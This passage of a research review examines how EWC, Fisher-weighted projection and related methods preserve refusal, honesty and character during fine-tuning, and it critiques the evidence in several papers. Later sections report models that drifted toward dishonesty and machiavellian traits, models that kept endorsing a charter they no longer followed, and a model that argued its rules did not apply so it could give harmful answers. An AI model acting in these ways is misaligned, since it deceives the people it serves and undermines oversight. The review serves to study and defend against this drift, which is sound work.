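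The strength of the penalty also involves a trade-off. *GAIN* (2026) applied EWC to LoRA while training a model on several domains in turn, and measured the change in error on the current and earlier domains:

| Penalty | Current domain | Earlier domains |
|---|---|---|
| None | −24.3% | +11.7% |
| λ = 10³ | −24.1% | +3.3% |
| λ = 10⁴ | −21.5% | −5.3% |
| λ = 10⁵ | −14.7% | −11.7% |

The weakest penalty removed most of the forgetting and gave up almost none of the new learning, while the strongest gave up about two-fifths of it. The researchers estimated the Fisher from only 64 sequences after each domain, so even rough scores can help protect skills. A refusal that disappears suddenly might not show such a gradual trade-off.

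### Constraining internal states as well

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that constraining the weights alone can't preserve safety. They consider a layer that multiplies its input $h$ by a weight matrix $W$ and applies a nonlinear function $f$. To first order, the change in its output is

$$\Delta y \approx f'(W_0h_0)\odot(W_0\,\Delta h + \Delta W\,h_0)$$

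where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and the subscript 0 marks values before fine-tuning. If a penalty keeps $\Delta W$ near zero, the term $W_0\Delta h$ remains, so the old weights can turn a change in the input into a change in the output.

This is correct for one layer, but for the same prompt, $\Delta h$ can arise only if training changed the weights in earlier layers. If no weights change, every internal state stays the same. The argument is therefore an objection to methods that protect only some weights, but it doesn't prove that a penalty on every weight must fail.

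Small changes can be dangerous in a deep network because later layers can amplify the errors they cause. If each of 32 layers adds an error of size $e$ and enlarges the error it receives by 10%, the final error is about 200 times $e$. A penalty based only on the size of each layer's change would not account for this growth. Fisher information does, at least near the anchor, because it measures each weight's effect on the final output.

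Peng and colleagues' method, CWAC, constrains both the weights and the internal states. For the weights, it collects the inputs to a layer's output matrix on harmful prompts that the original model refuses. It then restricts updates to directions in which those inputs hardly vary, so that $\Delta W$ has almost no effect when applied to them. For the internal states, it uses a sparse autoencoder to find features related to refusal. During fine-tuning, it runs harmful prompts through the model and penalises changes in those features. Unlike EWC, CWAC therefore needs access to safety data throughout training.

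They tested the method on three tasks: sorting film reviews, sorting news and solving maths problems. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 52.5% of the time on average, with task accuracy of 85.0%. With AsFT, the harmful share was 18.9% and accuracy was 78.1%. With CWAC, they were 10.8% and 85.1%. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CWAC reduced the harmful share from 66.0% to 9.8%. However, ordinary fine-tuning did unusually large damage in these tests. After training on film reviews alone, Llama-2 gave harmful answers 59.9% of the time, compared with 6.2% in Alssum and colleagues' experiment, so the size of the benefit may depend on the training settings and the judge.

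The ablation tests, which remove one part of the method at a time, weaken the claim that both constraints are necessary. Either the weight constraint or the constraint on internal states alone still led to fewer harmful answers than most of the competing methods, though using both worked best. The result supports adding a constraint on internal states, but it also shows that restricting weights can achieve much of the reduction in harmful answers if the restriction covers the right directions.

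The choice of direction also matters for internal states. *Safety Anchor* (2026) found that harmless training could move a model's internal states further than training that restored harmful behaviour. Between steps 120 and 480 of one harmful run, the distance from the original states stayed at about 35, while the harmfulness score rose from 12 to 59. A limit based on total movement would have detected almost no change. CWAC partly avoids this problem by tracking selected features, but it depends on the autoencoder finding the features that matter for refusal.

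## Experiments that used importance weights to protect safe behaviour

At least three papers have compared EWC with other methods during further training of language models and measured how often the models still refused. None reports the penalty strength λ or the examples used to measure importance. Both details matter because the best λ can change by orders of magnitude depending on how the Fisher is computed, as Van de Ven found, and there is little reason to expect a penalty to protect refusal if the examples contained no refusals.

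Two of the papers report the attack success rate (ASR). The first three rows of the table below come from Alssum and colleagues, with task scores for the new task. The last three come from *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, with task scores averaged over three tasks.

| Model and later training | ASR, no penalty | ASR, EWC | Task score, no penalty | Task score, EWC |
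|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, maths | 66.0% | 44.8% | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, film reviews | 6.2% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 92.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 46.4% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, four tasks | 36.7% | 17.4% | 59.1% | 59.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, four tasks | 44.2% | 40.2% | 46.5% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, four tasks | 16.6% | 14.1% | 54.2% | 55.0% |

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) lowered the attack success rate (ASR) in every row of the table, but cut it by more than half in only three. In two of those three, the model also did worse at the new task.

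### Refusal after maths, film reviews and code

Alssum and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-2-7B to refuse, then trained it again with LoRA for three passes over 5,000 maths problems, 5,000 film reviews or 10,000 programming tasks. They used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, to judge the responses, and averaged ASR over three lists of harmful requests. The anchor was the safety-trained model. They used a Fisher matrix from the safety training for another method in the paper, so EWC's importance scores probably came from the safety training too. If so, this is the most direct of the three tests.

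After maths training, the model with EWC still answered 44.8% of harmful requests. Its maths accuracy was one percentage point lower than without the penalty, a difference of five of the 500 test problems, which could easily be chance. After code training, EWC cut the share of harmful requests the model answered from 46.4% to 8.7%, but the model solved only 14 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test, compared with 34 without the penalty. Alssum and colleagues kept their training settings the same for all tasks. If those settings included λ, which sets the penalty's strength, the same penalty was too weak for maths and too strong for code. A developer could tune λ for each task, but one result per task isn't enough to tell whether any value would have kept the model refusing harmful requests while it learned to code well.

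Weights that do both exist, because another method in the same comparison found them. A-GEM keeps a small store of safety examples, 250 for maths and 500 for code. At each step it computes the new task's gradient $g$ and the gradient $g_s$ of the loss on stored examples. If the two point in conflicting directions, so that $g^{\top}g_s < 0$, it replaces $g$ with

$$g - \frac{g^{\top}g_s}{\lVert g_s\rVert^2}\,g_s$$

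which removes the part of the update that would make the stored refusals less likely. ASR was 0.9% after maths and 0.4% after code, with task scores of 22.6% and 20.7%. Premise 3, that a model can learn the task without disturbing what refusal needs, therefore looks sound for these tasks. EWC missed a solution that was available.

Two differences between the methods may explain this. A-GEM protects a direction that combines all the trained weights, whereas EWC scores each weight separately. A-GEM also recomputes its direction at every step, so it never uses an outdated score. However, it needs safety examples during training, and it did worse when 10% of the training data was harmful, with ASR between 6.8% and 16.6%.

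Alssum and colleagues did not test EWC on the harmful mixtures or measure how often the EWC-trained model refused harmless requests. The low ASR after code training may therefore partly reflect a general increase in refusals.

### Four tasks in sequence

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* used LoRA to train three chat models on general instructions from Dolly, then on maths, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. It measured attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench after each task and averaged the results over the stages and three runs. EWC did best on Qwen2.5-7B, where it halved ASR compared with training without it, with no loss in task scores. That model's ASR was 2.1% before any of this training, so EWC prevented a little over half of the rise. On Llama-3.1-8B, which started at 3.2%, EWC prevented about a tenth of the rise.

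The researchers write that EWC "worsens safety" on Llama-3.1, but the AdvBench figures they cite, 40.2% with EWC and 44.2% without, show a small improvement. On HarmBench, the attack success rate was higher with EWC (31.0%) than without it (27.8%), but this difference is smaller than the reported spread of 6.7 points for EWC. These results suggest that EWC had no clear effect on this model's safety.

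Training on a random sample of the data without any penalty gave an ASR of 31.9% on Llama-3.1 and 11.8% on Qwen3, both lower than with EWC. On HarmBench, Llama-3.1's ASR was 17.2% with the random sample, slightly more than half its ASR with EWC. EWC did better only on Qwen2.5, where its ASR was 17.4%, compared with 31.1% for the random sample. These results count against EWC, because an importance-weighted penalty should protect refusal better than simply training on less data.

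The task scores don't support the researchers' conclusion that EWC protects the parameters that matter for tasks but doesn't address alignment, because EWC hardly protected skills either. Under plain training, Qwen3's maths accuracy fell from 76.6% just after the maths stage to 40.4% at the end. Its final average over the three tasks was 50.6% without a penalty, 52.6% with EWC and 56.6% with O-LoRA, which learns each task in directions perpendicular to those of earlier tasks. A λ that was too small would explain EWC's weak results on both skills and values, but not why the same method halved ASR on Qwen2.5.

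The choice of examples used to measure importance may be part of the problem. The researchers wanted methods that need no curated safety data, so they may well have measured importance on the tasks themselves. In that case, the penalty was built to protect skills such as maths and instruction-following, and any protection of refusal was a by-product. The Qwen2.5 result would then be somewhat encouraging, like the Lithuanian experiment, where importance measured on general knowledge also preserved maths. But there was no uniform penalty for comparison, so EWC may simply have kept the model closer to its anchor weights.

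EWC made almost no difference to TruthfulQA scores, which were 38.1% with it and 38.2% without it on Qwen2.5, 38.0% and 37.8% on Llama-3.1, and 40.5% and 39.7% on Qwen3. Some of the loss was preventable, since O-LoRA scored two to five points higher than plain training on all three models.

Task order had a large effect. With the later tasks in two other orders, Llama-3.1's ASR with EWC was 15.5% and 12.8%, compared with 40.2% in the main experiment. The researchers did not report runs without a penalty for these orders, so it is unclear how much EWC contributed. In the first of these orders, a random sample of the data again did better than EWC, with an ASR of 7.8%.

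The researchers recommend selecting training data instead of restricting weights. Their method discards examples with unusually high or low loss from each batch, computes the gradient size for each remaining example, and trains on the fifth of the batch whose gradient sizes are closest to the median. The attack success rate was 10.2% on Qwen2.5, 18.3% on Llama-3.1 and 6.0% on Qwen3, lower than with EWC in all three cases. In an audit of the Dolly dataset, the examples with the largest gradients had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, many of them labels for classification tasks. A chat model would normally write much more, so these examples cause large updates away from its usual behaviour even though their content is harmless.

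With EWC, halving the pull on a weight halves how far it moves and cuts the quadratic estimate of the damage to a quarter. Removing the examples with the strongest pull could therefore make any penalty more effective. Limiting the size of each step instead leaves those examples pulling in the same direction. When the researchers limited step size, Qwen2.5's attack success rate (ASR) fell only to 31.2%.

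### Single weights and whole directions

*SafeAnchor* allows a rough comparison between protecting single weights and protecting directions. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on medical questions, then legal reasoning, then code, with 5,000 examples of each. Their safety score is supposed to average three things: the refusal rate on HarmBench, the score on TruthfulQA, and freedom from bias on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. Each figure after training averages five runs:

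| Method | Safety score | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Plain LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| EWC | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| Strict projection | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Relaxed projection | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| Full method | 85.2 | 61.4 |

On Llama, EWC recovered 18% of the safety that plain LoRA lost, but it also lost 13% of what the model had learned. On Mistral-7B-Instruct the figures were 19% and 13%. Strict projection recovered 75% of the lost safety on Llama and lost 18% of the learning. EWC also added little protection against prompts with adversarial suffixes. Llama refused 36.4% of harmful requests with these suffixes after training with EWC, compared with 31.2% after plain LoRA and 78.4% after the full method.

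The projection also starts from Fisher information, but it keeps the relations between weights that a diagonal score discards. The researchers computed an empirical Fisher matrix for each layer's adapter on 500 safety examples, which included both refusals of harmful prompts and helpful answers to harmless ones. About eight directions per layer accounted for 90% of the sensitivity. If the columns of $V$ are those directions, strict projection replaces each task gradient $g$ with

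$$g - VV^{\top}g$$

so that the gradient has no component along them. The relaxed version puts back part of what this removes in layers where the total sensitivity is low. The full method adds a penalty on changed outputs for safety prompts, and a short round of repair training if refusals drop too far.

EWC's diagonal scores may not be why it failed, because it differed from the projection method in other ways too. The researchers recomputed EWC's Fisher for each domain but do not say which data they used. If they used medical, legal and programming examples, EWC was protecting those skills and not refusal. The projection also constrains the gradient absolutely, like an infinite λ, whereas EWC's λ was finite and unknown.

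Wei and colleagues' freezing experiment partly addresses the difference in strength, because freezing is also an absolute constraint. Their model still stopped refusing with nearly half of its weights frozen. Together, the two results make it more plausible that protecting directions works better than protecting individual weights, but the experiments used different importance scores and different training data. A fair test would use the same 500 examples for a diagonal penalty and a full-matrix penalty, vary λ in both, and compare safety at equal task scores.

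*SafeAnchor* also provides some evidence on whether importance estimates stay accurate. The researchers recomputed the sensitive directions after each domain. Skipping this step lowered the full method's safety score from 85.2 to 80.1, so the old directions still provided most of the protection, but not all of it. Across all three domains, the leading directions kept an average cosine similarity of 0.82. Guo and colleagues saw much larger changes in sensitivity after full fine-tuning without protection. Restricting movement along the sensitive directions may help keep them stable.

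The strict projection lowered task scores by 4.4 points, which is a surprisingly large drop. Each of the adapters the researchers analysed has 131,072 trainable numbers, so removing eight directions from a task gradient that points in a random direction would take away only about 0.006% of its squared length. If the projection itself caused the drop, the task gradients must have had much more of their length in those eight directions than chance would predict. That fits Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that some directions have a large effect on whatever the model learns. A useful control would remove the eight directions that matter most for legal reasoning and check whether refusal survives nearly as well.

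The projection may also be less strict than its name suggests. The researchers trained with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser, which rescales each weight's update separately and can turn a projected gradient back towards a protected direction. For example, if the protected direction is an equal increase in three weights, a projected gradient of (2, −1, −1) is perpendicular to it. Adam's first step depends almost entirely on the gradient's signs, so it is roughly proportional to (1, −1, −1), and about one ninth of its squared length lies in the protected direction. Projecting the update after Adam has rescaled it would avoid this.

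The safety score has a more basic problem. It averages three components, so a score of 91.4 requires at least 74.2 on TruthfulQA, even if the model refuses every harmful request and shows no bias. The researchers don't report the components, but 74.2 would be remarkably high. In the three-model experiment above, the newer Qwen and Llama models scored at most about 50% on TruthfulQA after training, even with the methods that best preserved that score. Scoring rules for the test vary, so these results may not be directly comparable.

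An appendix to *SafeAnchor* treats 91.4 as a refusal rate instead, and sets the threshold for repair at 95% of it, or 86.8. According to the appendix, every run that fell below the threshold rose above it after repair. All five runs should then have finished above 86.8, but the reported average is 85.2. The threshold and the average therefore can't use the same measure, even though the starting value for both is 91.4. The large gap between EWC and the projection may well be real, but someone should repeat the experiment and report refusal, TruthfulQA and bias separately.

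### Importance scores in a new LoRA adapter

All three papers combined EWC with LoRA, which can leave part of the adapter without a penalty. In LoRA's product $BA$, $B$ usually starts at zero so that the new adapter doesn't change the model. While $B$ is zero, changing $A$ has no effect on the output, so a Fisher score measured then gives every entry of $A$ an importance of zero.

Suppose an adapter adds the product $ba$ to a single weight, with $b = 0$ and $a = 1$ at the anchor, and suppose the Fisher information for that weight is $F$. The score for $b$ is $a^2F = F$, and the score for $a$ is $b^2F = 0$. Training can raise the original weight by 1 in different ways:

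| Final $b$ | Final $a$ | Change in weight | EWC penalty at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | $0.5F$ |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | $0.125F$ |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | $0.005F$ |

All three changes damage refusal equally, but the last incurs a hundredth of the penalty of the first. Real training may never move $a$ that far, because the gradient with respect to $a$ is small while $b$ is small. Still, the penalty favours changes to the unprotected factor.

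Measuring importance after the adapter has learned something avoids the zero scores. *GAIN* measured importance after each domain, and EWC then protected skills well. Alssum and colleagues could have done the same if they used one adapter for both safety training and the later task, but they don't say whether they did. Penalising changes in the combined matrix $W + BA$ also solves the problem, but it requires storing an importance score for each entry of $W$.

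In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) put Fisher weights on internal states instead of using EWC. As a reason, they say that EWC is incompatible with LoRA because the base weights are frozen. That claim is too strong, since EWC can act on the adapter's own weights.

### Fisher weights that measure something else

Hossain and colleagues studied guard models, which screen requests before they reach a chat model. They trained three of them on 2,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and added a penalty on changes to internal states for a set of safety prompts. For each of several layers, they found 32 directions related to the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The weight on direction $u_j$ is

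$$F_j = \mathbb{E}_x\left[(u_j^{\top}h(x))^2\right]$$

where $h(x)$ is the internal state for prompt $x$. They then rescale the weights to average 1. They call this an approximation to the diagonal Fisher, but it is only the average squared activation. Fisher information would need the gradient of the model's log-probability with respect to movement along $u_j$. A direction whose activation is always 10 gets a raw weight of 100 even if the model's output ignores it. A direction with an activation of 0.5 gets 0.25 even if it decides the verdict.

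The reported gains are large. Granite Guardian, a guard model from IBM, refused 85% of harmful prompts before further training, none after training without the penalty, and 75% after training with it. But that test had only 20 prompts, so each one counts for five percentage points. The researchers also looked for refusal phrases, a method better suited to models that write refusals than to models that output a verdict. Llama Guard scored only 5% before further training and 15% after the training that was supposed to damage it.

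Granite's collapse looks more like a numerical failure than forgetting. The reported distance between its average internal states for harmful and harmless prompts fell from 12.19 to 0.00 after only about 190 steps of plain training. The result for WildGuard, another guard model, is more believable. On four standard sets of harmful requests, its ASR was 9.2% before training, 17.1% after plain training, and 3.6% after training with the penalty.

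Even if the penalty works, there is no evidence that its importance weights are responsible. Hossain and colleagues promise tests of each component but report no run with equal weights on all directions. They also adjust λ every 20 steps according to the conflict between the task and safety gradients, but their formula limits each change to 2.5%. With about nine adjustments, λ could have moved by only about a quarter from its starting value of 0.1. The simplest explanation for any benefit is that the method compares the model with the original on safety prompts at every step, which EWC does not do.

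Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, have a different problem with their Fisher matrix. Their method, AlignGuard-LoRA, splits each LoRA update into a part along the most sensitive directions and a remainder. It penalises the first part in proportion to sensitivity, restrains the second part more generally, and adds a further penalty when the two overlap. The Fisher matrix that picks out the sensitive directions is

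$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla L\,\nabla L^{\top}\right]$$

where $L$ is the loss of the new task. It therefore finds the directions that matter for the new task, not for refusal. If a direction controls refusal but has no effect on classifying sentences, this score leaves it free. Meanwhile the penalty restrains the directions the task depends on most.

Das and colleagues report that small movements along their chosen directions reduced refusals. As in Ponkshe and colleagues' tests, this could happen even if the directions aren't specific to refusal. On a test set of 5,000 harmless and 5,000 harmful prompts, AlignGuard-LoRA reduced the loss of alignment in a Llama 3 model by "up to 50%", which is the best case, not the average. Their main comparison of the method's components measures task accuracy, so it doesn't show which penalty protected refusals. The reference list also gives two different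 papers the same preprint number, which is a reason to check the rest of the work carefully.

### A robot that gives people more room

The clearest success for EWC outside language comes from robot navigation. In *Act on What You See*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked with OmniVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model that converts camera images and a goal into a path. They could tell from its internal states whether a person or an object was blocking the path, but the model steered around both the same way, so it had the skill of recognising people without the disposition to treat them differently.

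Wang and colleagues first trained the robot to leave more room for people, using 26,663 pairs of scenes in which they had replaced a person with an object. Its accuracy on a test of such pairs rose from 52.8% to 96.0%. The second stage trained the robot to slow down or stop before a likely collision, which could overwrite what it had learned in the first stage. Wang and colleagues measured EWC's importance scores between the two stages and used the weights from the end of the first stage as the anchor.

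Plain LoRA training in the second stage cut accuracy on the pairs of people and objects to 41%. Adding a separate path from a middle layer to the part of the model that chooses actions kept accuracy at 74% without any regularization penalty. EWC with importance measured on safe scenes, where no collision was near, raised it further. Freezing the middle-layer path then lowered accuracy slightly, and adding importance measured on the pairs brought it to 93%. Near-collisions still fell from 2,460 to 334, so the robot also learned from the second stage.

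The penalty worked best when the protected examples directly exercised the disposition, which supports premise 1. Safe scenes were still of some use. Without EWC, the second stage worsened the robot's behaviour in 25% of scenes that had been safe, compared with 3.6% with the complete method.

The result is still modest. On average, the trained robot gave a person only 4.5 centimetres more room than an object in the same place. Much of the protection came from the separate path rather than from EWC. The test pairs also posed the same kind of choice as the training pairs, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the disposition would survive in unfamiliar situations.

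*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results for agents that learn by trial and error. In one simulation, a two-legged robot loses a leg and later gets it back. It is rewarded for moving forward and penalised whenever it exceeds about 3.2 metres per second. In another, a robot arm has to do everyday tasks without tipping over a mug of coffee. Existing methods generally failed to respect the safety limits and avoid forgetting at the same time. The researchers also designed two versions of EWC for this problem, but their regularization strategies only partly eased the conflict.

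The running robot shows how such a conflict can arise. If importance measures only what earns reward, the penalty protects fast running, even above the speed limit, although forgetting how to run fast would make the robot safer. A chat model could have the same problem if a developer measured importance only on helpful answers. The penalty would then protect the tendency to help but not the judgement about when to stop.

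### Synaptic intelligence, memory aware synapses and the reverse experiment

None of these experiments tested SI or MAS on refusal. If the three scores are as closely related as Benzing argues, the results might resemble EWC's, although MAS could do better on a model that is almost certain to refuse. MAS would also be easier than SI to test on a released model.

The reverse experiment protects a model's skills while it learns to be safe. *SafeAnchor* cites one example, OGPSA (2026), which uses gradient projection to preserve task knowledge during safety training and so reduce the "alignment tax", the loss of ability that such training can cause. Success here wouldn't by itself show that the same method can protect values, because the two problems may not be equally hard. A model that can already write refusals may need only a small change to start using them, leaving its skills mostly intact,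 while learning a new skill can take thousands of examples and move the weights much further.

Running both experiments on one model would help separate these explanations. A researcher could protect maths during safety training and refusal during maths training, using the same number of protected examples and the same kind of penalty, then compare the results at equal distances from the anchor and at equal levels of new learning. If refusal still suffered more at the same distance, that would be evidence of a real difference between the two behaviours, and not just of one kind of training moving the weights further.

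## Honesty, character and other values beyond refusal

An importance-weighted penalty is unusually well suited to protecting refusal, because harmful requests are much alike, as are refusals. Honesty and broader character are far more varied, so a penalty that preserved refusal might not preserve them.

### Why honesty is harder to protect

Honesty depends on what the speaker believes, so the same sentence can be honest from one model and a lie from another. Honesty also applies to every topic, and honest answers share no standard wording, so the token that makes an answer honest may be "Paris", "no" or "11.4". Importance measured on a list of true answers therefore partly reflects how the model retrieves those facts, which is a skill.

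A list of neutral questions can also miss the disposition completely. Suppose the log-odds that a model answers truthfully are $b - wt$, where $b$ is the strength of its belief, $t$ is the strength of the temptation to say something else, and $w$ is how much temptation affects the answer. If $b = 3$ and $w = 0.5$, the model answers a neutral question ($t = 0$) truthfully 95% of the time and a tempting one ($t = 4$) 73% of the time. The Fisher information for $w$ is $t^2p(1-p)$, which is 3.1 on the tempting question and zero on the neutral one. If a developer measures importance only on neutral questions, training can raise $w$ to 1 without penalty. The model still answers 95% of neutral questions truthfully, but only 27% of tempting ones.

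Averaging importance scores over thousands of topics helps, because a weight that stores one fact gets a low score while a weight that supports honesty on every topic keeps a high one. But the weights used to recall facts are also shared across topics, so varying the topics isn't enough to separate honesty from knowledge.

### Measuring honesty apart from knowledge

TruthfulQA has the same problem, so its nearly unchanged scores under EWC are weak evidence about honesty. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tested whether a model's statements match its own beliefs instead of the facts. They ask about a fact three times in neutral terms to establish what the model believes, then put the model in a situation that rewards a false answer, such as writing a press statement. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts the belief.

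Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). None of the leading models tested in early 2025 was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. A test that rewards knowledge would have ranked many of the less honest models above more honest ones.

MASK scores can be misleading after fine-tuning, however. The main score is one minus the share of lies, and neither evasive replies nor replies from a model with no consistent belief count as lies. A model whose beliefs became less consistent during training could therefore appear more honest. Reporting honest, evasive and lying replies separately avoids this.

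### Restoring honesty after fine-tuning

The closest thing to an importance-weighted method for honesty repairs the damage after fine-tuning. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, define honesty as admitting ignorance when a question has no answer. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and it then tended to invent answers to unanswerable questions. A simple classifier trained on the original model's internal states could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions in the fine-tuned model, and 60 steps of training on suitable examples restored much of the honest behaviour. As with refusal, the model could still detect the relevant cases but was no longer disposed to act on them.

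Their repair scores each neuron, here a row of a weight matrix, by the empirical Fisher on 128 honesty examples and again on 128 examples of the new task. It then ranks neurons by

$$r = s_{\text{hon}}\,\log\frac{s_{\text{hon}}}{s_{\text{task}}}$$

which favours those that matter for honesty and not for the task. The method takes the top half of each layer, keeps only the 40% of layers where fine-tuning had moved these neurons most, and resets them to their old values. That changes about 20% of the parameters. A correction then adjusts the reset weights to work with the others.

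Shi and colleagues also tried resetting the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table shows averages over five tests. The refusal gap is how much more often the model declines unanswerable questions than answerable ones. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions it declines with the share of its refusals that are correct.

| Neurons reset | F1 | Refusal gap | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
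| None | 52.0 | 31.1 | 30.7% |
| Random | 54.2 | 23.0 | 29.7% |
| Chosen by score | 66.0 | 33.1 | 30.4% |
| Random, with correction | 65.4 | 36.3 | 29.6% |
| Chosen by score, with correction | 72.8 | 42.6 | 30.3% |

The gap is the better measure, because a model that declines everything gets an F1 of about 67 when half the questions are unanswerable. Choosing neurons by score beat choosing them at random by 6 to 10 points on the gap. This supports premise 2, since Fisher scores from a small sample identified weights that mattered for this kind of honesty. But without the correction, resetting the chosen neurons was barely better than no repair. The correction uses relations between weights, which a diagonal penalty ignores. Overall, Shi and colleagues report recovering 33.25% of the lost honesty.

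Admitting ignorance is also the part of honesty most like refusal, because each has its own stock phrases. A model could fully recover the habit of admitting ignorance and still lie about things it knows.

### Training a model against its own beliefs

Penalties that protect knowledge might even make honesty worse in some cases. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports. For each subject, they sorted the answers into five sets, from slightly wrong to absurd, and added a control set of correct answers. They then asked each trained model unrelated questions to see whether its general behaviour had changed.

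With maths, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst, with little loss of general ability. In all four subjects, the less plausible the training answers were to the original model, the more misaligned it became. The researchers also used directions in the model's internal states to track eight character traits. Dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism drifted most, and drifted further as the training answers became more wrong. This is a form of emergent misalignment, but nothing in the training data would look dangerous to a customer.

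A second experiment changed 12 facts from current events, one at a time. For each fact, one set of training data came from a model told to assert a false version, and another came from a model given a coherent story in which that version was true. The story-based data caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Among models trained on the bare assertions, misalignment was higher when a probe (a classifier that reads a model's internal states) still favoured the true fact more strongly. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another.

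Villegas-Suarez and colleagues conclude that the damage comes from saying one thing while representing another. The evidence is mixed. In the first experiment, the same kind of probe separated true from false answers less well as the training answers became more wrong, so by that measure the most misaligned models represented the truth most weakly. Only the probabilities the models gave to multiple-choice options still favoured the truth. Whether the explanation holds therefore depends on which measurement counts as the model's belief.

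If it is right, it creates a problem for importance-weighted penalties. Suppose a company updates a model with a new fact under a penalty that protects general knowledge. The penalty could preserve the old belief while the model learns to state the new one, and that combination went with the most misalignment in the study. Nobody has tested this, and the study covered only LoRA training on two model families. But the possibility is a reason to check what a model believes after an update as well as what it says.

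### Stances that change early in training

Values other than refusal can also change quickly when a model trains on data that nobody selected for the values it expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters through chat training. At regular intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and sampled five answers to each question. They then had GPT-4o estimate whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

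Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, set most of the models' stances. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca instead raised its support for immigration by 15 points. The models largely copied the data, in which 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

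Later training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers changed the stances less. With UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, support for immigration moved by 2 to 18 points depending on the algorithm. Bhatia and colleagues call such changes minimal, but one algorithm, SimPO, raised support for climate action by 27 points, more than Alpaca had moved the same kind of stance. They attribute the small changes to the two answers in a pair usually expressing similar values. When they built 9,453 pairs that clearly differed in values, the DPO algorithm raised support for immigration by 53 points, while PPO, which penalises departures from the earlier model's outputs, hardly changed it.

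An opinion on immigration is narrower than a value such as honesty. These models also began with no chat training, so the study shows more about how training creates stances than about how it erases them. The findings still matter for penalties because customers usually use supervised fine-tuning, which moved stances most, and a penalty with importance measured on refusals would protect political neutrality only by chance.

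### Character drift that refusal tests can miss

Refusal is a poor indicator of what happens to the rest of a model's character. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on the same harmless data with six training objectives. They measured the models' resistance to five jailbreaks and how often their answers to a personality questionnaire matched Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic traits.

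When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on maths, these traits became clearly more common only after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning caused the largest rise. There was no significant rise under an objective that penalises changes in the model's outputs, or under ORPO, which adds a comparison between safe and unsafe answers. TruthfulQA scores stayed roughly level under most objectives, so a developer relying on them would have missed the drift.

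Inoculation prompting protected refusal but not character traits. It adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to some training prompts, so that the model associates that behaviour with being asked for it. After 800,000 tokens, the model solved 73.5% of maths problems, compared with 60.0% under ORPO, and attacks on it succeeded 9.3% of the time, close to ORPO's 8.7%. But its character traits drifted as much as under ordinary fine-tuning.

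The output penalty showed the reverse pattern. The traits stayed stable, but the attack success rate, averaged over all amounts of maths training, was 11.5%, the highest of the six and above the 8.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the penalty protects robustness, but it strengthens the case that refusal and character can change separately. However, the questionnaire measures only how a model describes itself, so a stable score doesn't guarantee stable conduct. Baines and colleagues' dispatchers kept endorsing their charter after they had stopped following it.

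### Training that rewards breaking the rules

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) also studied conduct in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They taught gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer six listed cheeses, and favour America. The last two are easy to measure because the original model lacked them. They trained the model on documents about the rules, then on example answers, and then with reinforcement learning, using a judge to reward it for following the rules.

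They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Without constitution training, the share of these requests that drew harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The model trained on the constitution reached 60% by then, and the two were about level by step 120. The constitution's rule against harm may not explain the delay, because a model trained on a constitution without that rule was slowed about as much.

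The trained models had not forgotten their rules. The written reasoning before 92% of their harmful answers contained an argument that the rules did not apply, for instance because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model. Putting the constitution back in the prompt did not undo most of the damage. A penalty that perfectly preserved the models' knowledge of their rules would not have helped here, because training changed how the models applied them.

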